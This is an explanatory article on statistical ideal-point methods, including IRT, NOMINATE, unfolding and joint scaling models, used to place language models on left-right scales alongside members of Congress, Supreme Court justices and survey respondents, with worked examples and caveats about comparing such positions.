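# Placing language models on the same political scale as legislators and voters

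## What it means to give a language model a political position

Political scientists describe legislators, judges and voters by their positions in a political space, most often a line from left (liberal) to right (conservative). Researchers cannot observe these positions directly, so they estimate them from votes in legislatures, votes on courts and answers to surveys. Since 2025, researchers have also put bills, court cases and survey questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and analyzed the answers with the same statistical methods. This gives each model a position on the same scale as senators, justices or survey respondents. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues did this for 43 models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), comparing them with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national sample of American voters.

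### Ideal points and options

The method rests on the spatial model of politics, which represents policies as points in a space of one or a few dimensions. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and likes other policies less the farther they are from it. *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting* (Poole, 2005) applies this model to legislatures. Each legislator has one point, and each roll call (a vote in which each legislator's choice is recorded) has two, one for the policy that follows from a Yea and one for the policy that follows from a Nay. Legislators vote for the policy closer to their ideal point, "at least probabilistically".

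Suppose a bill would raise the minimum wage from $10 to $14. A legislator whose ideal is $13 votes Yea, and one whose ideal is $11 votes Nay. A legislator whose ideal is exactly $12 is equally close to both options, so $12 is the vote's cutpoint. Someone at $12.20 could easily go either way, because pressure from constituents or a good speech may outweigh such a small difference, while someone at $18 will almost never vote Nay. A researcher can therefore infer from a single vote only which side of the cutpoint a legislator is probably on. Votes with other cutpoints narrow the range. A legislator who votes for a raise from $10 to $12 but against one from $10 to $14 probably has an ideal between $11 and $12.

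Real data don't include the dollar figures. The researcher sees only who voted Yea and who voted Nay, and has to infer the ideal points and the cutpoints together from the pattern of who votes with whom. Two legislators end up close on the map because they vote alike.

For the American Congress a single line goes a long way. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, fitted a one-dimensional model to the House of 1999–2000 and correctly classified 89.9 per cent of 444,326 individual votes. (That figure flatters the model somewhat, since on a lopsided vote anyone who guesses the majority side will mostly be right.)

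### The records, and what replaces them for a chatbot

Researchers estimate legislators' positions from roll calls and judges' positions from votes on cases. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, coded each Supreme Court justice's vote from 1953 to 1999 as a vote to reverse or affirm the lower court. They dropped unanimous cases, which contain no information about how the justices differ. Voters don't vote on bills, so researchers use surveys instead. Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, estimated ideal points for ordinary Americans from survey answers and compared them with those of their representatives. Each bill, case or question in such an analysis is called an item, a term from educational testing, where statisticians use the same kind of model to infer ability from right and wrong answers.

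Even for people, an estimated political position depends on the kind of behaviour used to estimate it. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that different source data and assumptions can produce very different ideal points, and contrasts roll calls with the text of campaign platforms as an example.

A chatbot has no record of any sort until somebody makes one by asking. Aldahoul and colleagues made theirs as follows.

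| Group | Record of real choices | What the chatbot receives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Roll calls on bills and resolutions | A description of the bill, an instruction to answer as a member of the House, and the options Yay, Nay and Abstain |
| Supreme Court justices | Votes on decided cases | A description of the case, an instruction to answer as a justice, and the options Side A, Side B and Neither |
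| Voters | Answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey | The survey question, an instruction to answer as a voter, and the options Support and Oppose |

The same substitution works outside the United States. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions on which the parties had already voted. The prompt for the Spanish motions adds an option to abstain, to match how voting works there.

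Comparing a language model with voters is, in one respect, easier to justify than comparing it with legislators. A senator's vote has consequences: party leaders notice it, opponents quote it in the next campaign, and it may be part of a bargain over another bill. The model is given a description and returns a word. A survey respondent is in a more similar situation, since he or she also answers a short question without consequences, often with little background.

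### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If a chatbot answers "Support" to a question on gun control, "Support" was a likely continuation of that prompt. A researcher can set the program to pick the most probable token every time, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same answer on every run. The researcher can also let it draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the answers may then vary.

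The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a survey question, it may answer, but it may just as well write another survey question, because questionnaires list one question after another. In the second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on human judgements about which of several replies is best (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots.

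The second stage deserves scrutiny in political placement because people write the sample replies and rank the alternatives. Their preferences about tone, caution and perhaps politics can add to whatever the model picked up from the original text. Researchers who have access to a model from before and after this stage can give both versions the same items, as Aldahoul and colleagues did for three model families, to see at which stage a lean appears.

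Base models also show that a single answer may mean little. Aldahoul and colleagues tried, and then excluded, a base model that chose the first option listed in the prompt on every item. A scaling program would have accepted those answers without raising an error.

### Ideology as a pattern of answers

Aldahoul and colleagues define a language model's ideology by its behaviour. When asked repeatedly about politics, a model expresses a relatively stable pattern of positions, which researchers can locate in the political spaces they already use for human actors. "Ideology" is shorthand for this pattern, used without claiming anything about beliefs or inner states.

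Political scientists are in much the same position with people, because they do not observe a legislator's convictions either. Martin and Quinn similarly cautioned that their scores for justices summarise observed behaviour. The scores are calculated the same way whether justices vote sincerely or strategically, but one can read them as true ideal points only by assuming that the votes are sincere. If justices vote strategically, the scores describe revealed preferences.

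Aldahoul and colleagues state explicitly that the parallel has limits. The discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a party or social group, and the embarrassment of contradicting oneself in public all push a person's opinions towards some coherence. None of these acts on a language model. Any consistency in its answers is a by-product of the training text, the structure of the network and later training, which rewards replies that sound reasonable and consistent. A senator's answers on taxes would predict their answers on guns, but researchers need to check whether the same is true of a model.

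The bigger difference between people and models is how much their answers depend on context. A person's views usually stay fairly stable when the wording or setting changes, while a model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the role it assigns and the program's settings. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of response distributions, one for each combination of role, instructions and other design choices, rather than a single hidden ideology for the researcher to uncover. A study measures one of these distributions, a role-conditioned position.

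A "stable pattern" and a "family of positions" are compatible if the pattern has to be stable only within a given condition. The same prompt, or a light rewording of it, should produce the same pattern, but changing the role from voter to justice may produce a different one. A sentence such as "this model is a moderate Democrat" is therefore incomplete without the role, the instructions and the model version.

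A deeper objection is that a model told to pretend to be a voter may be predicting what a typical voter would reply, so its coordinate might describe its picture of voters rather than the model's own position. The behavioural definition cannot rule this out, since prediction and expression both produce a pattern of answers. Aldahoul and colleagues partly address this by repeating the survey questions without any role, and again with an instruction to answer as a language model. Most answers stayed the same among models that still took a stance. This is evidence against the objection for survey questions, but the objection remains stronger for the roles of legislator and justice.

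The paper's reason for measuring a pattern with such uncertain origins is practical. A slant in a chatbot's answers could influence people who ask it about policy, whether or not anything like conviction lies behind it. Whether it does influence them is a separate question, which the paper tests with an experiment on voters.

### Why "ideology" and not "bias"

Most earlier work on the politics of language models uses the term "political bias", which Aldahoul and colleagues avoid. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would have to be the distance from the politically neutral position, and nobody has a good definition of that position. Candidates include the median voter, the midpoint between the two parties in Congress, a refusal to answer, and an even-handed summary of both sides, but a chatbot that meets one of these standards can fail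 the others.

The zero on the scale is a convention and does not mark a neutral point. Clinton and colleagues compare this to temperature, where a number means little until people agree on Fahrenheit or centigrade. Both the origin and the unit of a policy space are arbitrary, so the researcher has to fix them by some rule, which need not be based on fairness. One rule puts the liberal senator Kennedy at −1 and the conservative senator Helms at +1. Another sets the average legislator at zero, so electing more Republicans moves the zero to the right.

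Many researchers keep the word "bias", which expresses a reasonable worry that a product used by people of all parties might favour one of them. The word does little harm when the writer names the benchmark, as in "to the left of the median survey respondent", because others can't check the claim "biased to the left" without knowing the point of comparison.

### Measuring with a model and measuring a model

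Two lines of research share most of this vocabulary but study different things. One uses language models to measure where politicians stand. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of each of the 5,151 pairs of senators in the 116th Congress and asked which senator was more conservative. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank players from match results. Other researchers give a model a text, such as a senator's tweet, and ask for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) proposes using models in place of expert raters when a shock disrupts the usual surveys.

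The answers in this kind of work can be checked against existing measures. Wu and colleagues' scores for senators correlate at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used scores based on roll-call votes. The correlation is weaker within each party, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans, so a good part of the overall correlation comes from telling the parties apart, and the prompt had already given each senator's party.

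The other line of research, the subject here, treats the model as the respondent. Researchers ask it whether to support a bill, whereas Wu and colleagues asked which senator is more conservative. No outside score exists to confirm the result, and a model's success at comparing senators is no evidence about its own positions. It could rank all the senators correctly and still answer every policy question like a committed libertarian.

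Placing a model on a political scale and using a model to rate others are related tasks, because a model's own leanings might affect its ratings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses four models to judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. It takes the politicians' ideology from human experts rather than from the models, and it accounts for each model's individual bias. Aldahoul and colleagues, in a single paper, place models on scales and also use a panel of three models to classify the slant of replies that other models wrote.

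### When distances mean something

A scaling program needs only a table of choices, with a row for each actor and a column for each item. Anyone can add a row for a chatbot and the program will return a coordinate for it, but it will also return one for a row of coin flips. A coordinate is therefore no evidence that a model has a political position.

Measuring distances between groups is harder still. Bafumi and Herron stress that ideal points have meaning only relative to one another. Separate estimates for senators and House members are generally not comparable, even if both run from −1 to +1, just as a mark of 70 in one exam does not equal a 70 in another. Comparing them requires placing both groups in a common policy space. Researchers usually do this through joint scaling, which fits one model to both groups' answers on shared items. This method assumes that actors at the same position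 have the same chance of giving the same answer, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose one item is a bill to raise the government's borrowing limit under a Democratic president. Many Republican senators vote Nay, partly to make the president's party take responsibility for an unpopular measure, so the program treats a Nay as a sign of being on the right. A chatbot reads a two-line summary in which default sounds harmful and answers Yea, and the program moves it towards the Democrats. After enough bills of this kind, the chatbot may sit well inside the Democratic group without having expressed any liberal view on policy, and its distance from a Republican senator will partly reflect that the two were answering different questions. Poole warned that spatial maps "are worthless" to a user who does not understand both the spatial theory and the politics of the legislature behind the votes.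 If the map includes a chatbot, the user also has to know what the item meant in the prompt.

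## How votes and survey answers are turned into positions

*The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) includes a small part of the table that a scaling program would take as input for the Senate of 2005–2006. Here are five of the senators, with each bill's subject in place of its number.

| Senator | Military commissions | Defence spending | Border fence | Nuclear trade with India | Gulf oil drilling |
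|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell (R) | Yea | Yea | Yea | Yea | Yea |
| Snowe (R) | (no vote) | Yea | Yea | Yea | Nay |
| Leahy (D) | Nay | Yea | Nay | Nay | Nay |
| Sarbanes (D) | Nay | Yea | Nay | Yea | Nay |
| Stabenow (D) | Yea | Yea | Yea | Yea | Yea |

All five voted for defence spending, so that column doesn't help distinguish their positions. Snowe has an empty cell, but the program can estimate her position from her other votes. Stabenow was a Democrat, but her row is identical to McConnell's, so a program given only these five votes would put them at the same point. It takes many more votes to distinguish them. Similarly, a chatbot's position after a handful of items depends heavily on which items the researcher picked.

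### From distances to a probability

The standard model for such a table is the two-parameter logistic model, a member of the item response theory (IRT) family, which estimates actors and items together. It follows from the spatial theory in a few lines, and Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, give the derivation. Call the actor's ideal point θ, the policy that follows from a yes y, and the policy that follows from a no n. The actor's utility for each policy falls with the square of its distance from θ, and a random term stands for everything that the positions leave out:

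U(yes) = −(θ − y)² + random term

U(no) = −(θ − n)² + random term

The actor answers yes if U(yes) is the larger. Subtracting the second line from the first makes the two θ² terms cancel, which leaves

U(yes) − U(no) = 2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2) + difference of the random terms

Apart from the random part, this is a straight line in θ that crosses zero halfway between the two policies. Seo and colleagues let the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), because the difference between two such terms has a convenient distribution, the logistic. If the random terms have scale s, the result is

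P(yes) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

with b = (y + n)/2 and a = 2(y − n)/s.

The cutpoint b is the position at which the probability of a yes is one half. The discrimination a sets how fast that probability changes as θ moves past b. It is positive if yes is the answer on the right and negative if yes is the answer on the left.

If s is 4, the bill that raises the minimum wage from $10 to $14 has a cutpoint of $12 and a discrimination of 2 per dollar. A legislator whose ideal minimum wage is $13 votes Yea with probability 0.88, one at $12.20 votes Yea with probability 0.60, and one at $18 almost always votes Yea.

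The discrimination is large if the two policies are far apart or if there is little randomness in the choice, and votes alone can't separate these effects. For the same reason, the votes don't reveal y and n. A choice between $10 and $14 has the same cutpoint as one between $11 and $13, so the model shows where a bill divided the chamber but not how radical the bill was.

The same model appears in the literature under other names. Gerrish and Blei multiply the ideal point by a "polarity" and add a "popularity", so the cutpoint is minus the popularity divided by the polarity. Clinton and colleagues use normally distributed errors, which give a probit curve instead of a logistic one. According to Gerrish and Blei, this choice has little empirical effect for legislatures. However, it changes the units. Logistic discriminations are roughly 1.7 times as large as probit ones, so raw values from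 a program that uses one curve aren't directly comparable with those from a program that uses the other.

### Three items worked through

Suppose a researcher already knows the item parameters for three survey questions. "Yes" is the conservative answer to each, all three have a = 2, and their cutpoints are −1, 0 and +1. A respondent answers yes, yes, no.

The maximum-likelihood position is the value of θ that makes the product of the three answers' probabilities largest. At θ = 0 the product is 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.88, or about 0.39. At θ = 1 it's about 0.43. The product is largest at about θ = 0.55, where it's 0.96 × 0.75 × 0.71, or about 0.51.

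A second respondent answers no, yes, yes, rejecting the mildest conservative position and accepting the strongest. The maximum-likelihood θ is again 0.55.

When the items have equal discriminations, the estimate of θ depends on how many answers are yes, not on which items got them. This is because the only term in the log-likelihood containing both θ and the answers is the one where θ multiplies the number of yeses. The estimate is the θ at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, which happens when the three probabilities of a yes add up to the number of yeses observed. At θ = 0.55 the probabilities are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29, which add up to 2, so the estimate is 0.55 whichever two items got a yes.

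| Answers to the items at −1, 0 and +1 | Estimated θ | Likelihood at that θ |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| yes, no, yes | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| no, yes, yes | 0.55 | 0.009 |

At every value of θ, the last pattern is about 55 times less likely than the first under the model. Yet both patterns give the same estimate and the same standard error (about 0.76), because in this model the standard error depends on θ and the items, not on which items the respondent accepted. A researcher who reads only the program's table of positions and standard errors will not notice that the last pattern fits badly. The likelihood of the individual answers does show the poor fit, and the person-fit tests described in a later section are based on that likelihood.

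If items differ in discrimination (a), the model uses a weighted count instead of a simple one, with each yes weighted in proportion to its item's a. Very different response patterns can still give the same position (θ).

If a respondent answers yes to all three items, the probabilities can't add up to exactly 3 at any finite position, so the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows and there is no best estimate. Bayesian methods avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption about where actors are likely to be, made before seeing their answers. With a standard normal prior, the most probable position would be about 1.1. That estimate is reasonable, but much of it comes from the prior. The same is true when a chatbot gives the liberal answer to every question.

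### Estimating actors and items together

In a real study, the researcher doesn't know the cutpoints or the discriminations. In *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, Luque and Sosa (2022) count one unknown coordinate per dimension for each actor, and one unknown discrimination per dimension plus one other parameter for each item. With 100 senators, 500 roll calls and one dimension, the program has to estimate 1,100 unknowns from at most 50,000 individual votes.

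The likelihood of the whole table is the product of the probabilities in its cells. Multiplying them assumes that each answer is independent of the others, given θ and the item parameters. Votes on two nearly identical amendments to one bill violate this assumption, because a senator who votes for one will vote for the other. The program still counts the two votes as separate pieces of evidence.

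The Bayesian procedure that Luque and Sosa describe repeats a cycle of steps. It uses the probit version of the model, which is equivalent to assuming that each vote reflects a hidden number, positive for a yes and negative for a no.

1. Draw a hidden number for every vote, consistent with the vote and with the current guesses about actors and items.
2. Treat the ideal points as known, and find each item's parameters by a regression of its hidden numbers on those points.
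3. Treat the items as known, and find each actor's ideal point by a similar regression.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, discarding the early rounds.

In steps 2 and 3, the program draws a value at random from the range that the regression supports. The average of an actor's draws is the estimated position, and their spread measures its uncertainty. Drawing these values is slow on large tables. Seo and colleagues get maximum-likelihood positions much faster, with standard errors that closely match those from a parametric bootstrap, in which the researcher simulates new votes from the fitted model and re-estimates everything.

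### Fixing the scale

The data don't determine a unique scale, because different sets of parameters give every vote the same probability. Statisticians call this the identification problem. Adding 5 to every ideal point and every cutpoint leaves θ − b unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the discriminations leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Reversing the sign of all three moves conservatives from the right of the scale to the left, also without changing the probability of any vote.

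As a commenter on a blog post by Gelman (2004) explained, setting the average ideal point to zero stops the scale from shifting but still lets it stretch, so the researcher must also set the standard deviation to 1. Alternatively, the researcher can fix two actors, such as Kennedy and Helms, at chosen values. This also determines the scale's direction, which the mean and standard deviation do not.

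Leaving the direction of the scale unfixed can distort the estimated positions. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) estimated positions for the 92nd Senate this way, and the draws for Barry Goldwater, a famous conservative, jumped between the two sides of the scale. Averaging those draws could have made him look moderate. Requiring Ted Kennedy's position to be negative put all of Goldwater's draws on the conservative side.

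A two-dimensional map can also be rotated. Each actor has two coordinates and each item has two discriminations, and a vote depends only on the sum of each coordinate times the matching discrimination. Rotating the actors and the items by the same angle leaves that sum unchanged. A map with economic policy running left to right and social policy running up and down therefore fits exactly as well as one tilted by 45 degrees, on which each axis mixes the two. Luque and Sosa recommend using one more anchor than there are dimensions, so three for a plane, and choosing legislators with known and clearly different politics as the anchors.

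If a researcher sets the scale's mean and standard deviation using people and language models together, adding 43 models with similar answers changes every senator's score even though no senator has changed a vote. Anchoring the scale on people avoids this. Reporting distances as ratios, such as a language model's distance from Kennedy divided by the distance from Kennedy to Helms, also helps because shifting, stretching or flipping the scale doesn't change them.

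### NOMINATE, principal components and ordinal models

NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, is the main alternative for analyzing roll calls and the source of the DW-NOMINATE scores. Clinton and Jackman (2009) contrast it with their own quadratic model, which uses a different utility function. In NOMINATE, utility follows a bell curve around the ideal point, so it drops steeply at moderate distances and then levels off.

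The choice between quadratic and bell-curve utility hardly matters for most legislators, since a squared distance is a good approximation to the top of a bell curve, as Luque and Sosa note, but it does matter at the extremes. Suppose a legislator wants a minimum wage of $30 and has to choose between $10 (Nay) and $14 (Yea). Under quadratic utility, this legislator is the most likely in the chamber to vote Yea. Under a bell curve with a width of a few dollars, both options have a utility of almost zero, so the probability of a Yea is close to one half. It never falls below one half, because the closer option never has the lower utility.

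A researcher who wants results comparable with the published scores for Congress has a good reason to use NOMINATE. The Bayesian IRT model is better suited to small voting bodies and short voting records. Clinton and colleagues said their version could be applied to a legislature of any size, with any number of roll calls and any voting histories, however extreme. Other researchers use versions of it for courts and surveys.

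Principal components analysis is older and simpler. The researcher codes the answers as numbers, say 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the method finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows. That sum becomes the first axis. The method has no theory of choice, and Luque and Sosa object that methods of this kind recover no ideal points and give no probability of voting for or against anything. It also has no cutpoints, so a researcher can't measure how surprising a particular answer was, which was the only way to tell the two respondents in the three-item example apart. Missing answers have to be dealt with before the calculation can start. The method is still useful for a first look, and for data that are already numeric, such as ratings from 0 to 100.

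Survey questions often have more than two answers, and merging "strongly agree" with "agree" loses information. The generalized partial credit model keeps the categories separate by applying the logistic formula to neighbouring pairs. Among people who choose either category k or the one below it, the probability of choosing k is logistic(a(θ − bₖ)). Each step between categories has its own b. With two options, this reduces exactly to the two-parameter model, as Duck-Mayr and Montgomery point out in a 2020 draft of their paper.

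If a question has the options oppose, neutral and support, with a = 1 and steps at −0.5 and +0.5, a respondent at θ = 0 chooses them with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. In the closely related graded response model, the formula gives the probability of answering in category k or higher.

Either model suits answers with a real order, such as five degrees of agreement. It is less clear that "Abstain" and "Neither" belong in such an order. Putting them in the middle assumes that those who choose them stand between supporters and opponents, but a chatbot may choose "Neither" for reasons unrelated to holding a middle position.

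### How many dimensions

A model with more dimensions always fits the data it was estimated from at least as well as one with fewer. Researchers usually judge whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters by penalizing complexity or by testing the model on votes left out of the estimation. For Congress, a second dimension improves the fit only slightly. Over the history of Congress, DW-NOMINATE predicts about 83 per cent of votes with one dimension and about 85 per cent with two.

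Lopsided votes inflate the percentage of votes a model classifies correctly, so the 2020 draft of *Ends Against the Middle* also uses the aggregate proportional reduction in error. This is the number of minority votes minus the model's errors, divided by the number of minority votes. In 203 divided Supreme Court cases, a standard one-dimensional model classified 87 per cent of votes correctly. Its reduction in error was 0.60, meaning that it made 60 per cent fewer errors than guessing that every justice votes with the majority.

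Averages over a whole chamber can also hide individuals whom the model fits badly. Gerrish and Blei fitted a one-dimensional model to the House of 2009–2010 and got 98 per cent of the votes right, but only 80.0 per cent for Ron Paul, a Republican from Texas, and 83.3 per cent for Baron Hill, a Democrat from Indiana. Paul consistently opposed American involvement in foreign wars, unlike most Republicans, and Hill strongly supported gun rights and opposed adoption by same-sex couples, so neither was voting at random. A one-dimensional model places such people nearer the middle of the scale, even though they hold strong views on particular issues. It would do the same with a chatbot that had an unusual mix of views.

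The obvious remedy is to add a second dimension, but the program returns only a second column of coordinates, and the researcher then has to work out what they might mean. Luque and Sosa describe a method, which they credit to Jackman (2001), of fitting a single dimension and then reading the items whose discriminations can't be distinguished from zero. If there are many such items and most concern, say, religion or regional spending, that subject is a candidate for the second dimension. If there are few, one dimension is probably enough. Researchers who used this method settled on one dimension for Argentina's lower house between 1989 and 2003 and for Colombia's Senate between 2010 and 2014.

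The name given to a dimension remains an interpretation. Luque and Sosa also report the opposing view that dimensions needn't match the subjects of bills, and that a second dimension in a Latin American legislature may reflect coalitions or regional divisions instead of ideology. A chatbot's position on an axis that separates the government's allies from its opponents would be hard to interpret, since the chatbot belongs to neither group.

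Gerrish and Blei tried to avoid the naming problem by using the text of the bills. Their model identifies the issues in each bill and lets a lawmaker's position vary by issue. On a bill honouring AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the ordinary model misclassified 31 of 408 votes and theirs misclassified one. But their model needs an extra parameter for every lawmaker on every issue, and a short questionnaire, unlike a long roll-call record, doesn't provide enough data to estimate them.

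Lei and Rodriguez (2026) warn that adding dimensions to graded response models often fails to fix poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret. They are concerned with misfit that comes from the shape of the curve.

### When both ends vote against the middle

In all the IRT models so far, the probability of a yes is monotonic, meaning that it can only rise or only fall as θ moves from left to right. This follows from the derivation, where the θ² terms cancelled because the actor was comparing exactly two policies.

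Legislators at opposite ends of the scale sometimes vote the same way for different reasons. In February 2019 the House voted on a spending bill to prevent another partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it had no money for the border wall, and some of the most liberal Democrats opposed it because it did too little to reduce funding for detention facilities. The liberals were in effect comparing the bill with a third policy that wasn't up for a vote. A monotonic model assumes that support steadily rises or falls along the scale, so it treats the liberals' votes as evidence that they resemble Republicans.

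Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the best-known example of a legislator whom these models misplace. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that DW-NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than about 90% of House Democrats in the 2019–2020 Congress, just to the left of the chamber's median, although she has a reputation as one of its most liberal members. The usual two-parameter model also placed her and three allies, known as the Squad, among the moderates.

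Surveys have the same problem whenever a statement describes a middle position. A respondent who disagrees that current immigration enforcement is fine may want much more of it or much less. Supreme Court justices can also dissent from opposite sides. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), the Court struck down a state tax because it discriminated against commerce between states. Scalia and Thomas dissented because they said the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling did not exist. Ginsburg and Kagan accepted the doctrine but thought the majority read it too strictly. In a 2020 draft, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that the most extreme justices of both wings were on the same side in about a quarter of the 203 divided cases.

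A standard model usually estimates a discrimination near zero for a single item like this, which treats the item as unrelated to ideology. This wastes information but doesn't necessarily misplace anyone. The model starts to misplace people at one end when they repeatedly vote with the other end, as the Squad did.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's remedy is the generalized graded unfolding model, which psychologists proposed in 2000. It splits each visible answer into two hidden ones. An actor can disagree from below, agree from below, agree from above or disagree from above, and the probability of agreeing is the sum of the two middle cases. Let δ be the position where agreement is most likely and x = θ − δ the actor's distance from it. For an item with two answers,

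P(agree) = [exp(a(x − t)) + exp(a(2x − t))] / [1 + exp(a(x − t)) + exp(a(2x − t)) + exp(3ax)]

In the denominator, the 1 represents disagreeing from below and exp(3ax) represents disagreeing from above, while t sets the width of the zone of agreement. With a = 1 and t = −1, the probability of agreeing is 0.73 at δ, 0.57 at a distance of 1 on either side, and 0.12 at a distance of 3. The model has one more parameter per item than the standard model. If δ lies far outside the range of the actors, they are all on the same side of the peak, and the curve is again monotonic for practical purposes.

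The new model makes a large difference for a few extreme actors and little for the rest. For the House, with 438 members and 846 votes, it moved the Squad from among the moderates to the most liberal end and left most other members roughly in place. For a ten-question survey on immigration, its scores correlated at 0.936 with those from a graded response model. Its scores matched respondents' own description of their ideology only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.627 against 0.618 for the graded response model.

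Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested whether their unfolding model mistakes a second dimension for ends-against-the-middle voting. They simulated 100 actors and 400 votes from an ordinary two-dimensional model, and their method recovered the first dimension almost perfectly without making that mistake. They concede that the method could make it if the second dimension were tied to extremity, for instance if party loyalty declined towards the edges of each party. That could be true of the Squad, and the votes alone can't rule it out. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery rely instead on the members' public statements that the bills didn't go far enough.

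The unfolding model handles only one dimension. Its likelihood also has several peaks, so estimation needs a special sampler that runs parallel chains and lets them swap places. On the Supreme Court data this took 42 minutes, compared with 15 for the standard method. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes with no ends-against-the-middle pattern, the positions from the two methods correlated at 0.999, so using the unfolding model where it isn't needed mainly makes estimation slower.

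If a standard scaling program places a chatbot near the median of the 2019–2020 House, it will also place it close to Ocasio-Cortez. The chatbot may be there because it supported compromise bills, and Ocasio-Cortez because she rejected them. Fitting both kinds of scaling model to the human votes before adding the chatbot shows which legislators' positions differ between the two. Those legislators are poor reference points for describing the chatbot's position.

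## What the shared questions must have in common

In 1963 the political scientists Warren Miller and Donald Stokes published the first measurements covering both members of Congress and their constituents, and compared the two by correlating them. Christopher Achen objected in the 1970s that a high correlation doesn't mean that legislators are close to their voters. Nor does it show that a chatbot is close to senators or survey respondents.

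Suppose the average voters of three districts want minimum wages of $10, $11 and $12, and their representatives want $15, $16 and $17. The correlation between voters' and representatives' positions is perfect, but each representative wants $5 more than the district's average voter. In another state with the same voters, the representatives want $10.50, $10.50 and $11.50. The correlation drops to 0.87, but each representative is only 50 cents away from the average voter in the district.

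*Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch 2013) shows algebraically that a regression has the same weakness. If a researcher measures voters in units half as large, the slope of legislators' positions on voters' positions halves, even though no one's views have changed. The slope can only test whether legislators respond to voters at all, because a slope of zero is zero in any units. Achen proposed using the squared distance between a legislator and the average constituent instead. That requires both groups to be on one scale, which Miller and Stokes did not have.

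Even if ten chatbots came out in the same order on a scale built from Senate votes and on one built from survey questions, a researcher would still not know how far any of them is from a senator.

### Ways to join two scales

If two groups have no items and no members in common, a scaling program can shift or stretch each group's scale separately, so distances between the groups are meaningless. To compare the groups, the researcher needs items or members that appear in both.

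The most common choice is a set of bridging items. Bafumi and Herron asked survey respondents about bills Congress had voted on, and found that members of Congress are more extreme than their constituents. To place the House and Senate on the same scale, they used votes on conference reports, which put the same final text of a bill before both chambers, and assumed that four members who moved from the House to the Senate kept their positions. Lewis and Tausanovitch report data on 8,219 respondents and 629 elected officials, with 17 of the 64 survey questions corresponding to a vote or public position of the officials.

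Those four members are bridging actors. Shor and McCarty, in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures* (2011), used bridging actors to compare state legislatures with each other and with Congress. Legislators in Ohio and Texas vote on different bills, but many had answered the same recurring survey of candidates, and their answers link each state's roll calls to a common questionnaire. Other researchers have used interest groups and newspaper editorial boards as bridging actors, treating their public positions on bills as votes.

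A bridging actor has to hold the same position in both settings, and this requirement can rule out the question a researcher wants to study. Lewis and Tausanovitch give the example of a study of how members of Congress shift after a landslide in the midterm elections. To measure the shift, the researcher must first assume that some members didn't move. Similarly, a chatbot that has given answers on both court cases and bills could bridge justices and legislators only if it held the same position in both roles, and a chatbot's position can change with the role it is given.

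Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, which dates from 1977, ties people together through politicians they have all rated. Survey respondents place several politicians and themselves on a scale such as 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). They use the numbers differently, so the method assumes that respondent i's placement of politician j is

zᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢζⱼ + error

where ζⱼ is the politician's true position, αᵢ is the respondent's personal shift and βᵢ the personal stretch. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens’ Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, then undo the distortion in the respondent's placement of himself or herself: the ideal point is (self-placement − αᵢ)/βᵢ.

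For example, if three politicians' true positions are −1, 0 and +1, a respondent who places them at 2, 4 and 6 has an α of 4 and a β of 2. A respondent who places them at 4, 5 and 6 has an α of 5 and a β of 1. If both respondents place themselves at 5, the first has an ideal point of 0.5 and the second has an ideal point of 0.

Hare and colleagues found that in American election surveys, liberals tend to place politicians too far to the right and conservatives tend to place them too far to the left, which makes the respondents look more moderate than they are. Uncorrected self-placements therefore understate how polarized the electorate is.

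Swatton (2023) proves in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* that the method needs at least three politicians rated in common. With only two, each respondent's shift and stretch can reproduce both placements exactly, wherever the politicians really stand, so there is no unique solution. The standard program in the statistical language R still prints positions of 0 and 1 in that case.

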